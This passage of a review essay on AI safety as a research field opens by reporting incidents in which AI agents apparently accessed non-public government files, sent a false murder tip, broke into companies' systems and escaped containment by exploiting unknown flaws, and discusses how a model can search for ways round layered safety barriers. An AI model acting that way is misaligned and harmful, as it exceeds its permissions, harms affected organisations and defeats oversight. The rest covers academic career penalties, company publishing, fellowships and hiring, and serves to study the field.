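Disclosure is a separate matter. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, so nearly all of the delay came from failing to notice them. OpenAI's conduct in another case is harder to judge without knowing when it noticed the incident. According to *Profitable Panic*, an opinion newsletter that plays down the year's incidents, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company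 took 84 days to tell the government. OpenAI needed better monitoring if it noticed the access on day 80, but if it noticed on day 4, somebody chose to wait, and improving the model or its test environment would not have prevented that delay.

The newsletter blurs the same distinction when it describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip about a murder to a website in July. It refers to a two-month delay, but according to its own dates, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police nine days later. Similarly, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists Google's announcement in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' systems in May, but these dates do not show when Google found out.

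A search found no analyses of these incidents by sociologists of accidents or safety engineers. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* borrows Perrow's phrase for the attack on Hugging Face, but argues that people should expect and even welcome such incidents because they help everyone prepare for deliberate attacks. Perrow drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that safety researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis, while security specialists saw missing precautions. Each group found the kind of cause it was trained to look for, and in Anthropic's case both kinds were present.

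### Parts that look for a way out

OpenAI's models, unlike Anthropic's, had escaped by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. Unlike a stuck valve in a power plant, a model can search for a way round the safety system. This changes how likely two barriers are to fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts, and independently, both fail once in a million. If a model that gets past the first barrier can then get past the second half the time, both fail once in 2,000. NASA met a version of this problem with Challenger, which it launched partly because the rocket joints had a backup seal. The failure of the first seal caused the backup to fail as well.

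AI companies also lack the conditions in which high-reliability organisations did well. They replace their models every few months and do not fully understand them. Leveson and colleagues describe a US Navy programme that had kept its submarines from flooding through hull failure for 45 years. But the programme protects against one kind of disaster, under military command, and the Navy is not competing to launch submarines first. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of software safety engineering apply to AI but argues that developers cannot rely on them alone.

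Sociological theories of accidents allow for parts of a system that pursue goals. Sociologists have studied power plants and aircraft carriers because the people in them take shortcuts and find ways round rules. *Workerville* (2026) extends this approach by studying how an organisational setting affects the safety of AI agents. The comparison between agents and employees has limits, because an agent does not fear dismissal and a company can run a thousand copies of it that share the same weakness. Researchers can test whether agents respond to rules, rewards and supervision as employees do.

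Better organisation and better models also prevent different harms. A sealed test environment would have protected the three organisations from all of Anthropic's models, including the one that ignored the evidence, but it would not help once a company deliberately connects a model to real systems. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to let AI agents respond first when online services break down, and compares this to automating a control system. The aircraft carrier's rule works because aborting a landing is almost always safe, and the same is true of stopping a test. Stopping an agent halfway through repairing a hospital's computer system could leave it worse than before, so the person with the stop button would need to understand what the agent was doing.

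## Academic careers: what changing fields costs a researcher

A machine learning researcher who switched to studying how organisations cause accidents would be leaving the subject on which she built her reputation. Large studies of scientific publishing suggest that her first papers on the new subject would attract less attention than her old ones. Other studies find that people who combine distant fields publish slightly less and win fewer grants. None of these studies sampled AI safety. They also do not all measure the same thing, since a researcher can change fields without combining them, and a team can combine fields without any member leaving her own.

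### How far a researcher has moved

A pivot is a researcher's move away from the subjects of their earlier work. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured pivots in 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with those its author had cited before. The score runs from 0, if the mix of journals is the same, to 1, if there is no overlap.

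Suppose a researcher has cited only three journals in her life:

| Journal | Citations in earlier papers | Citations in the new paper |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning journal | 40 | 0 |
| Statistics journal | 30 | 3 |
| Law review | 0 | 4 |

The similarity between the two columns is the sum of their row-by-row products, divided by the product of their lengths. A column's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Here the row-by-row products add up to 30 × 3 = 90 and the lengths are 50 and 5, so the similarity is 90/250, or 0.36. The size of the pivot is one minus the similarity, or 0.64.

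This formula treats any two journals as equally different. If the researcher had replaced her two old journals with two others on the same subjects, she would have scored 1, the same as if she had moved entirely to law. Real reference lists in neighbouring subjects usually share many journals, so the problem is less severe in practice than in this example.

Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The difference also appeared among papers by the same person, so it does not arise just because weaker researchers change fields more often. It has grown over the past five decades, as one would expect if fields now take longer to master.

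These figures are for single papers, so they can overstate or understate the effect on a career. Suppose the penalty is entirely causal and applies only to the first paper after a move. A researcher who writes ten papers with small pivots can expect 0.74 high-impact papers. If one of the ten is a large pivot, she can expect 0.69, and so small a drop is little reason to avoid the move. But a doctoral student may have only three papers when she applies for jobs. Her chance of having at least one high-impact paper is about 21% if all three are close to her earlier work, and 16% if one is a large pivot.

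### Why papers on a new subject do worse

One possible reason is that the work is weaker. Newcomers may repeat old mistakes or miss what specialists already know. Hill and colleagues found that when researchers made larger pivots, their papers drew less on established combinations of earlier knowledge and were less likely to be published. Both findings fit this explanation, although a paper might also depart from the usual combinations because it is original.

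The work may instead be just as good but less well received. Specialists may not recognise the author's name, or may never see the paper because she still presents at her old conferences. A good paper that few people read can get as few citations as a poor one. The patents are slight evidence against this explanation, since those with larger pivots also had less market impact, which academic readers barely influence. A more direct test would use conferences that hide authors' names from reviewers. If newcomers' papers received equally good scores but fewer citations after publication, reception would be the more likely cause.

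Selection is harder to exclude, because comparing papers by the same person removes permanent differences in ability, but people may change direction at bad moments. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers about projects that had changed course between the grant and the publication. Some changes followed a lucky discovery, others a failure or a demand from the institution. If a researcher moves because her project has failed, her next paper may be poor because she is salvaging what is left of that project.

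The Covid-19 pandemic gave thousands of researchers a reason to change fields even if their earlier projects had not failed. Several of Coburn's interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had redeployed them. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persisted in Covid research despite the enormous demand for it, which makes failed projects a less convincing explanation for the whole penalty. But Covid researchers were in a hurry, and those from the most distant fields had the most to learn. A researcher who retrained for two years before publishing might do better.

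The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, had one evaluator review a working-paper version of the study. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that the evaluator praised its breadth and data but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also raised the timing of rewards. Some of the benefit of a first paper in a new field may come from the second and third papers it leads to, and a method that judges each paper separately will miss much of that benefit. Another concern was that if a journal loses interest in a subject, an author who still works on it may have to publish in and cite other journals, which the formula could record as a pivot. Finally, the evaluator questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

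The study therefore provides convincing evidence that papers far from an author's earlier work are cited less, but much weaker evidence about why. The right remedy depends on the cause. Newcomers need training or a collaborator if their work is weaker, but more training will not help if specialists ignore good work by outsiders.

### Combining fields without leaving one's own

Hill and colleagues' formula also shows why a pivot differs from an interdisciplinary paper. Suppose a machine learning researcher who has cited only machine learning journals and a lawyer who has cited only law reviews write a paper that cites both equally. Each has a pivot of 0.29, although neither had to learn the other's subject. If the machine learning researcher kept writing such papers for ten years, her pivots would soon fall to nearly 0, but every paper would still combine the two fields.

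The sociologist Erin Leahey and her co-authors Beckman and Stanko studied such combinations in about 32,000 papers by 854 scientists at American research centres (*Prominent but Less Productive*, 2015, a draft of an article published in 2017). They scored each paper from 0 to 1 by how varied its references were, giving more weight to combinations of distant fields. Citing geography and optics together, for example, raises a paper's score more than citing civil and chemical engineering together.

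Scientists who combined distant fields published less but were cited more. In *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey (2018) associates a rise of 0.10 in the interdisciplinarity score with 9.6% fewer articles over a career and 6.2% more citations. The 2015 draft compares a scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity, who published 24 articles and had 297 citations, with one at the 20th, who published 26 and had 253.

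The extra 44 citations overstate the benefit, because the figure appears to compare scientists who wrote the same number of papers. Once Leahey and colleagues included the citations lost through writing fewer papers, the overall effect was slightly negative. Interdisciplinary scientists also had more papers that were cited very often and more that were hardly cited at all. This unpredictability is a greater risk for someone with three papers than for someone with sixty.

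Scientists published less when they combined distant fields within a single paper, but those who wrote separately for several fields published no less than others, and possibly more. Working repeatedly with the same people reduced the penalty, as did working in a field where such combinations were common. In a small survey about 68 recent papers, researchers reported worse communication within the team on the more interdisciplinary ones, although the differences were of borderline significance.

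Leahey and colleagues found little sign that reviewers were biased against interdisciplinary work. At two journals, interdisciplinary papers took no longer to review than others. That test covered only papers the journals eventually published, so it cannot show whether they rejected more of the interdisciplinary ones. In a second test, preprints that later appeared in journals were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that had not. If the delay comes mainly from doing the work, time and a steady collaborator would help researchers more than journals that are more open to interdisciplinary papers.

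Researchers who cross fields may find funders harder to please than journals. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian grant scheme over five years. Applicants had divided each project by percentage among fields chosen from a list of 1,238 codes. Bromham and colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields. Their equation predicts that 20.5% of proposals scoring 0 will be funded, compared with 14.7% of those scoring 1. At those rates, an applicant would need about five attempts per grant with single-field proposals and about seven with the broadest ones.

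Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, and the number of investigators was almost unrelated to how many distant fields a proposal covered. The disadvantage was therefore associated with the breadth of the project and was not caused by having more people on it. Bromham and colleagues leave the explanation open. Panels may lack anyone who can judge the whole proposal, or broad proposals may really be less focused. Applicants whose earlier work was unusual may also have had fewer publications to show.

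### Who gets hired

*Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the newest large study of hiring, complicates this picture. It followed 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then got tenure-track posts at American universities. It scored the work each person did during the doctorate with the same kind of measure that Leahey and colleagues used.

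In the social sciences, a rise of 0.1 in the score lowered the odds of a post at one of the top 5% of universities by 10.5%. A social scientist with a 5% chance of such a post would have about a 4.5% chance after the rise. The odds fell by 11.2% to 13.1% in physics and engineering, the life and earth sciences, and biology and health. Mathematics and computing showed no clear penalty overall, but one did appear among graduates of the best universities.

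Zheng and colleagues found that about 22% of their sample worked in a different field from their doctorate, but the share was 29.6% at the top 5% of universities. Even after they allowed for other differences, people who had moved to a distant field were more likely to get a post at a top university than those who had stayed in their field. The penalty for interdisciplinary work fell mainly on people who applied within their own discipline.

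A department may judge candidates from its own field differently from those trained elsewhere. When a sociology department hires a sociologist, it can compare her with many others who publish in the journals its staff read. If half her work is on machine learning, she may look like a candidate with half as much sociology. A computer scientist who applies to the same department brings expertise its staff lack, and they may not expect her record to look like a sociologist's. Zheng and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that top departments already had staff whose work was less interdisciplinary, and that these departments' less interdisciplinary recruits did work closer to that of their new colleagues.

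The study does not establish that changing fields is good for a career, because everyone in the sample got a tenure-track job. People who changed fields and never found one are missing. Departments may also hire outsiders only when they are exceptional. That could also explain why interdisciplinary recruits at top universities later published more than their colleagues, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that universities undervalue such candidates.

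The study also suggests that the hiring pattern may disadvantage women, because their doctoral work was more interdisciplinary on average. Leahey and colleagues found no such difference between men and women, but the researchers they studied were older and mostly in science and engineering.

None of these studies follows researchers to a promotion decision. In its summary of the 2017 article, the business school Maryland Smith (2017) warns that publishing fewer papers could deter young academics who are trying to get tenure. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the number of papers. The 18 researchers Leahey interviewed for a second study had avoided this problem because they already had tenure when they won fellowships to train in another discipline. Most still found the training slow and difficult. A philosopher learning law said there was not enough time in the day to read everything,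 and another fellow could not find a mentor in his second field. These were established professors with a year's funding, so a student with neither advantage would probably find it harder.

### What a paper is worth in another department

Some of the cost comes from the way each discipline publishes. The usual practices in the four fields have many exceptions, but they differ enough to cause trouble:

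| Field | Main outlets | Usual time to acceptance | Order of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Conference papers | Three to four months | Main contributor first, supervisor often last |
| Economics | Journal articles | Often two years or more, with revisions | Traditionally alphabetical |
| Law | Law review articles, books | Often weeks, since authors can submit to many reviews at once | Often a single author |
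| Sociology | Journal articles, books | Often a year or more, with revisions | Often a single author, otherwise usually by contribution |

A hypothetical economist has five years before her university considers her for tenure. She finishes one paper a year, and journals take another two and a half years to accept each one, so only the papers from years one and two will be accepted by the deadline. If she spends the second year on a paper for a machine learning conference, the conference may accept it within four months, but she will have only one journal article. If she spends the fourth year on it, she will still have two journal articles and will give up only a working paper.

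The real calculation is less simple, because committees read unpublished work and ask outside experts for letters. But long delays still make the early years especially valuable, and those are also the years when she would most easily learn another field's methods.

If a machine learning student finishes an economics paper in the third year of a five-year doctorate, it may still be under review when she applies for jobs. In that same year she could have finished a conference paper, had it rejected, improved it and submitted it to the next conference. Even if economists read the economics paper, it could count for little with a hiring committee that does not know which economics journals are good.

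Author order causes smaller misunderstandings. Suppose an economist, Zhou, and a student, Abbott, write a paper with three other people and list the names alphabetically. Economists will draw no conclusion from the order, but a machine learning researcher may assume that Abbott, listed first, did most of the work and that Zhou, listed last, runs the laboratory. If the team instead follows machine learning practice and lists a legal scholar third of five, her law school may not know what she contributed, because many of the articles it evaluates have only one author.

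Researchers often cannot publish the same paper at a conference and in an economics journal, because many economics journals will not take a paper that has already appeared in full in conference proceedings. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation therefore lets authors publish only an abstract, so that they can still send the full paper to a journal. An arrangement like this is easy to adopt, but it helps only with papers that both fields would accept.

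The penalties could be smaller or larger in AI safety than in the fields these studies covered. Leahey and colleagues found smaller penalties where interdisciplinary work was common, and people from many disciplines already work on AI safety. But they found the largest loss of output in work that combined distant disciplines, as a paper combining machine learning with law or sociology would. Hill and colleagues' journal-based measure may also work poorly in machine learning, where much of the important work appears at conferences or as preprints.

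The safest choice for a junior researcher is probably to stay in her own field and work repeatedly with the same person from another field. Her department can recognise her main line of work, and the team gets quicker with practice. She still has to find a collaborator whose own career allows it. For an economist in her second year, the joint paper could displace half of the journal articles she would otherwise publish.

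## Company laboratories, fellowships and forums: what work gets done and rewarded

An economist who leaves her university for an AI company no longer has to satisfy a tenure committee, but the company will also value some kinds of work more than others. AI companies have the best records of what happens when people use their models, yet they publish little about it. Much other AI safety research takes place in non-profits and short fellowships, which train people and judge their work in their own ways.

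### What companies and universities publish

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex had nothing by Anthropic, so the team added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They then searched the collection for words such as "safety" and "bias", and had a language model check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the team credited OpenAI with half a paper.

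Counted this way, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability (16% against 12%). They concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to the universities.

To see who studied the risks of products in use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for terms connected with eight subjects. The rates in the last two columns follow from their counts:

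| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
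| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Together, these subjects account for about 4% of all company papers on generative AI and 6% of all university papers on it. Those totals include papers on making models faster, so 4% is not the share of companies' safety research that covers these risks.

The companies write less than the universities mainly about medicine, misinformation and finance. They wrote about accuracy twice as often as the universities did, perhaps because a model that invents facts is harder to sell. The two groups wrote about behaviour almost equally often, so the universities neglect that subject too.

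Lack of access may explain this. A medical school can test a public model on clinical questions without the company's help. To learn how months of flattery affect ordinary users, it would need their conversations or an expensive trial. The companies have the conversations, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, since records that reveal bias or manipulation could help someone sue them. With only 16 and 6 papers on behaviour, though, the table is weak evidence for any explanation.

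### Work that a count of papers misses

The search terms were crude. The terms listed for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses would probably not count. The terms for behaviour included "reward-hacking", which researchers often study before release. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, although these sometimes discuss risks such as persuasion. The citation figures are also fragile, because the collection omits an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and all the OpenAI papers it includes have fewer than 18,000 combined.

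Companies may also study their products without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues accept that companies revise models in response to user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was withholding research from competitors.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes a former OpenAI employee who described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications during company review. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A gap in the published record can therefore mean that nobody did the study or that a company did it and kept the results private, and outsiders cannot tell which.

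Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share records of their systems in tiers. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that took part would get some legal protection, as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Sharing records would give outside researchers data, but they would still need a university department to reward them for using it.

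### Who links companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between companies and universities, although people often move between them. To look more closely at such moves, social science doctoral students at Columbia University mapped co-authorship among the 1,815 researchers who wrote 200 AI safety papers published from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the researchers belonged to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced the most papers, but elite universities were more central in the network. The students took this as a sign that the companies are insular.

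Like Roytburg and Miller, they also looked at which authors lie on the shortest chains linking other authors. Fewer than 10% of authors had several affiliations, but this group made up more than 60% of those scoring above the 75th percentile on this measure. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

The top group can contain at most a sixth of the authors, not a quarter, because under 10% of all authors make up over 60% of it. This is probably because most authors tied at zero. Someone with a single paper cannot connect anybody, because her co-authors are already linked to each other. She has also had little chance to record a second affiliation. The method therefore creates part of the relationship between affiliations and influence, and comparing authors with the same number of papers would be fairer.

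The students chose the 200 papers by hand. They began with landmark papers, followed discussions on social media, forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four expert reading lists. They wanted to reproduce what practitioners regard as the canon. When a commenter asked them to state this criterion more openly, one of them replied that any sample chosen by judgement is "opinionated". They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting the sample, which is reasonable since Roytburg and Miller's search terms matched many irrelevant papers.

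Another commenter pointed out that the sample seemed to omit many papers from fellowships. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows often list their university as their affiliation, so universities may look central partly because of work done during fellowships. The students agreed to check.

A larger collection of papers suggests that the companies are less closed. In a classification of every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, Google DeepMind researchers were authors of 107 safety papers but led only 42. The method tended to credit universities with leading joint papers, so the company probably led more than 42. Joint papers also need not cross disciplines. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 26 were about policy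 and governance. Policy researchers usually publish elsewhere, but a machine learning student who reads only papers from these conferences will rarely see their work.

### How newcomers learn what counts

An epistemic culture is the set of values and habits through which a community produces knowledge and decides what to believe. Critics of the AI safety community have used the idea to study its forums and career advice, its forecasting, its research papers and its prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds forums about the future of AI, chooses a job based on what she reads there, and spends her evenings on papers posted to the same forums.

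These activities can reinforce each other. Career advisers tell students which problems matter most, and prizes pay for answers to questions the community has already chosen. Forecasts also affect how people work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that somebody who expects human-level AI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. Someone who feels that way would be even less likely to spend time learning another discipline, such as sociology.

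Forum membership rules also affect whose opinion counts. The AI Alignment Forum is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to join. Applicants need the trust of existing members, which they can earn by posting good work on LessWrong. An economist with a strong publication record would still have to build a reputation with those members.

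Money strengthened this culture. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large grants to people and organisations in the community. It closed later that year when his company went bankrupt. However, the study of epistemic culture does not compare AI safety with other fields. Economists also have prizes, favourite questions and senior people whose approval matters, so having such a culture does not show that AI safety is unusually closed.

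### Getting a fellowship, then a job

Fellowships are now a common way into the field, and they have become very selective. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* reports that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application, including a two-hour coding test and a three-hour work test. A lawyer who wanted to study liability for AI might fail such a coding test, although not every type of project necessarily requires one.

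MATS scheduled a ten-week fellowship for autumn 2026 covering alignment, security and governance, with new tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found or build organisations. Fellows receive $5,000 a month plus housing and meals, and another $8,000 a month for computing. This is generous support for experiments on models, but it is less suited to studies of people. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, not counting recruitment or analysis, so a fellow could hardly finish a similar study in ten, even with money for participants.

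Short projects on models can produce surprising and practically important results without human subjects. In one project from Anthropic's fellowship, as Anthropic describes it, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Harmful traits passed between models in the same way, even after rigorous filtering.

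At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. The interviewees said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hired only candidates who needed little help. They considered a recommendation from someone they already trusted the best evidence about a candidate, and gave little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

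Candidates from other disciplines are at a disadvantage, even if nobody undervalues their subject, because AI safety employers don't know their referees. A sociologist may be recommended by the best judges of fieldwork in the country, but the employer will not know how much weight to give their praise. A fellowship could give her a referee the employer trusts, if she can pass the coding test. MATS runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that they are a valuable route to jobs, but its explanation is plausible.

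For governance jobs, the interviewees wanted people who knew how government works and could explain technical subjects to non-experts. They thought much of this knowledge came only from experience, such as an internship in a government office. These skills are closer to those of a civil servant than to those of a researcher in political science or law.

### What employers advertise for

In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, Zurek (2026) analysed three years of advertisements from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. The board tags each post with the main skills required, and a post can have several tags.

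| Employer | Posts | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37% | 14% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 48% | 55% |
| Non-profits | 440 | 47% | 30% |
| Universities | 229 | 86% | 22% |

The companies most often wanted information security, in 49% of posts, followed by software engineering, in 39%. Across all employers, only 44 posts (1.2%) had the legal tag, and 27 of those also had the policy tag. The board has no tag for economics, sociology or psychology. A post for an economist would probably be tagged "research", along with posts for people who train models, so these figures cannot show how many social scientists the companies want.

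Zurek concludes that the field probably does not need to attract people from law, finance or data. But job advertisements, like Vael's count of vacancies, measure jobs rather than need, and employers will not advertise for expertise they don't realise they lack. 80,000 Hours also chooses which jobs to list by how important it thinks they are, so if it undervalued sociology, its board would contain few jobs for sociologists however many existed.

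*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the newest estimate of the field's size, puts the total at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff at each worked on AI safety. Similarly, the non-technical figure does not show how many lawyers and social scientists work in the field, because it also includes campaigners and grant-makers. Two organisations on the technical list are labelled "interdisciplinary", with five staff each.

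The estimate overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It lists one organisation twice, and an employee of a Cambridge research centre commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there worked on risks from advanced AI. But it counts only 40 technical staff at Anthropic and no non-technical staff, although Zurek found 253 Anthropic posts on the job board in three years. Some of those will have been repeats or vacancies that nobody filled, but 40 still looks low. The estimate also leaves out people at ordinary universities who do not call their work AI safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a rougher estimate, suggesting that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

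The fellowships are training many people for a small field. One review of hiring, based partly on unpublished data, gives a forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 people completing research fellowships in 2026 and a guess of several hundred for policy fellowships. At least a few policy programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met their requirements.

A founder who helped to build MATS has argued that the field gives researchers more status, more pay and better access to advisers than people who start organisations or run programmes. He admitted that he had a personal stake and little hard evidence. Many of the successful founders he named are also researchers, which weakens his case somewhat because it suggests that people can do both. But the job advertisements give his argument some support. Only 8.6% of 349 leadership posts had the research tag, while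 52% had the management tag, so employers seek leaders with skills that research fellowships do little to teach.

If he is right, joint work between disciplines may suffer too, because the person who finds a lawyer, agrees on a question with an economist and recruits participants may get little credit for it.

### Why researchers built a system of their own

The AI safety community did not separate from universities entirely by choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". People who wanted to work on it needed other employers and funders, and many found them through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The movement's largest AI safety funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million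 to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

Working outside universities has advantages. Even a conference paper takes months to appear, and by then the model it tested may be out of date. Companies have computing power that a university cannot afford, and their staff may be able to study the internals of models that nobody else can, although some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Non-profits pay for fast research with fewer commercial constraints. Peer review in computer science is also poor, with overworked reviewers passing papers to ChatGPT. A researcher who posts her results on a forum may get better criticism within a day.

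Forum readers pointed out flaws in two of the studies described here. They told the Columbia students about the missing fellowship papers and the problem with affiliations, and they identified organisations that had been overcounted in the headcount. Journal reviewers might have taken a year to provide the same comments.

Transformer argues that the community has lost outside scrutiny and public trust by working this fast. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic work and reinvent existing methods. Critics compare research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. They worry that a close-knit group of researchers who expect dangerous behaviour will be too ready to see it.

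These examples suggest a problem, but they do not show that peer review would solve it. Ape language researchers, for example, belonged to universities and published in journals. Researchers could test this directly by planting the same errors in 50 papers, then posting half on a forum and sending the others to a conference, with the participants' consent. If forum readers caught more errors in the code and conference reviewers caught more in the statistics or the reading of earlier work, researchers would know when to use each.

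Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, some said they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and others said they were busy and nobody wanted to publish. The first answer is the most worrying for work across disciplines, since people who think this have no reason to look for an economist or a sociologist.

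The community may matter less as the subject grows. Safety papers at the three machine learning conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS. Five of the 9 were linked to a known AI safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. They may bring more academic habits, but most have probably trained in computer science, since they publish at machine learning conferences.

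### Social research inside the companies

AI companies employ people to study the effects of their products. Strauss and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's work on testing AI systems together with the people and institutions that use them, Anthropic's studies of flattery, and a 2019 OpenAI paper on the social effects of language models. Anthropic also publishes an economic index about the use of Claude, and it studies real conversations with Clio, a tool that protects users' privacy. Clio covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, so it misses the customers of businesses that build products on Claude, who may use the model in quite different ways.

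The job board lists 90 company posts with the policy tag, but people in those posts may spend their time answering regulators' questions rather than doing research. A better measure of social scientists' influence would be what happens to their findings. Research can change a release, as tests for biological risks did in 2025. To show that a social scientist's finding had a similar effect, a company would have to disclose the finding, when the people in charge saw it and what they then changed.

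A study of how the public uses a model can start only after release, so it can affect updates and later models but not the decision to release that model. This gives companies a practical reason to focus on testing before release, in addition to the commercial reasons that Strauss and colleagues suspect. Companies could still do some social research before release. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in short conversations with paid participants, and a company could run the same experiment on an unreleased model.

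## Institutions built to bring the fields together

AI companies decide for themselves how much social research to do. Several outside institutions have tried to bring the disciplines together by holding a joint conference, recruiting people from distant fields, funding their work or asking them to write a report for governments. Participants are easy to count, but it is much harder to find out whether these efforts change how engineers design studies or what regulators decide.

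### One conference for two communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings safety and ethics researchers together at an annual conference, first held in Paris on 6–7 February 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes that first conference as free but invitation-only, with invitations based on a statement of interest or an abstract. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, it drew experts from universities, civil society, industry, the media and government. Gillian Hadfield, one of the panellists, had compared AI rewards to incomplete contracts when she held posts in law and economics. By 2025 she was a professor of computer science.

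The second conference, in 2026, attracted more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The article calls it the year's most important meeting on AI governance, so it is not a neutral account. Its figures also do not show how many of the researchers were lawyers or sociologists.

Some of the money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which is associated with one side of the dispute. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for AI labs to pause, and many ethics researchers criticised the letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its notice with the same title (2026) lists another $1.95 million. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees quoted $300,000 for a human study, so the two grants together would pay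 for about twelve. The conference may still be a good use of the money, since it may lead to many studies.

Two of the 17 researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed were disappointed with the conference. A governance researcher felt that it still reflected safety more than ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher thought the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". But ethics researchers do have some influence over how IASEAI is run. The CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation whose director joined IASEAI's council, names Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell as members of the council's community committee. Both are well known for research on the present effects of AI.

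Roytburg and Miller point out that calls for papers, including IASEAI's, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, so an author has to choose one before anyone reads the paper. But AIES, one of the two main ethics conferences, lists alignment and the supervision of advanced AI under the same heading as fairness and bias for its 2026 meeting, according to AlgoSoc (2026), a Dutch research programme.

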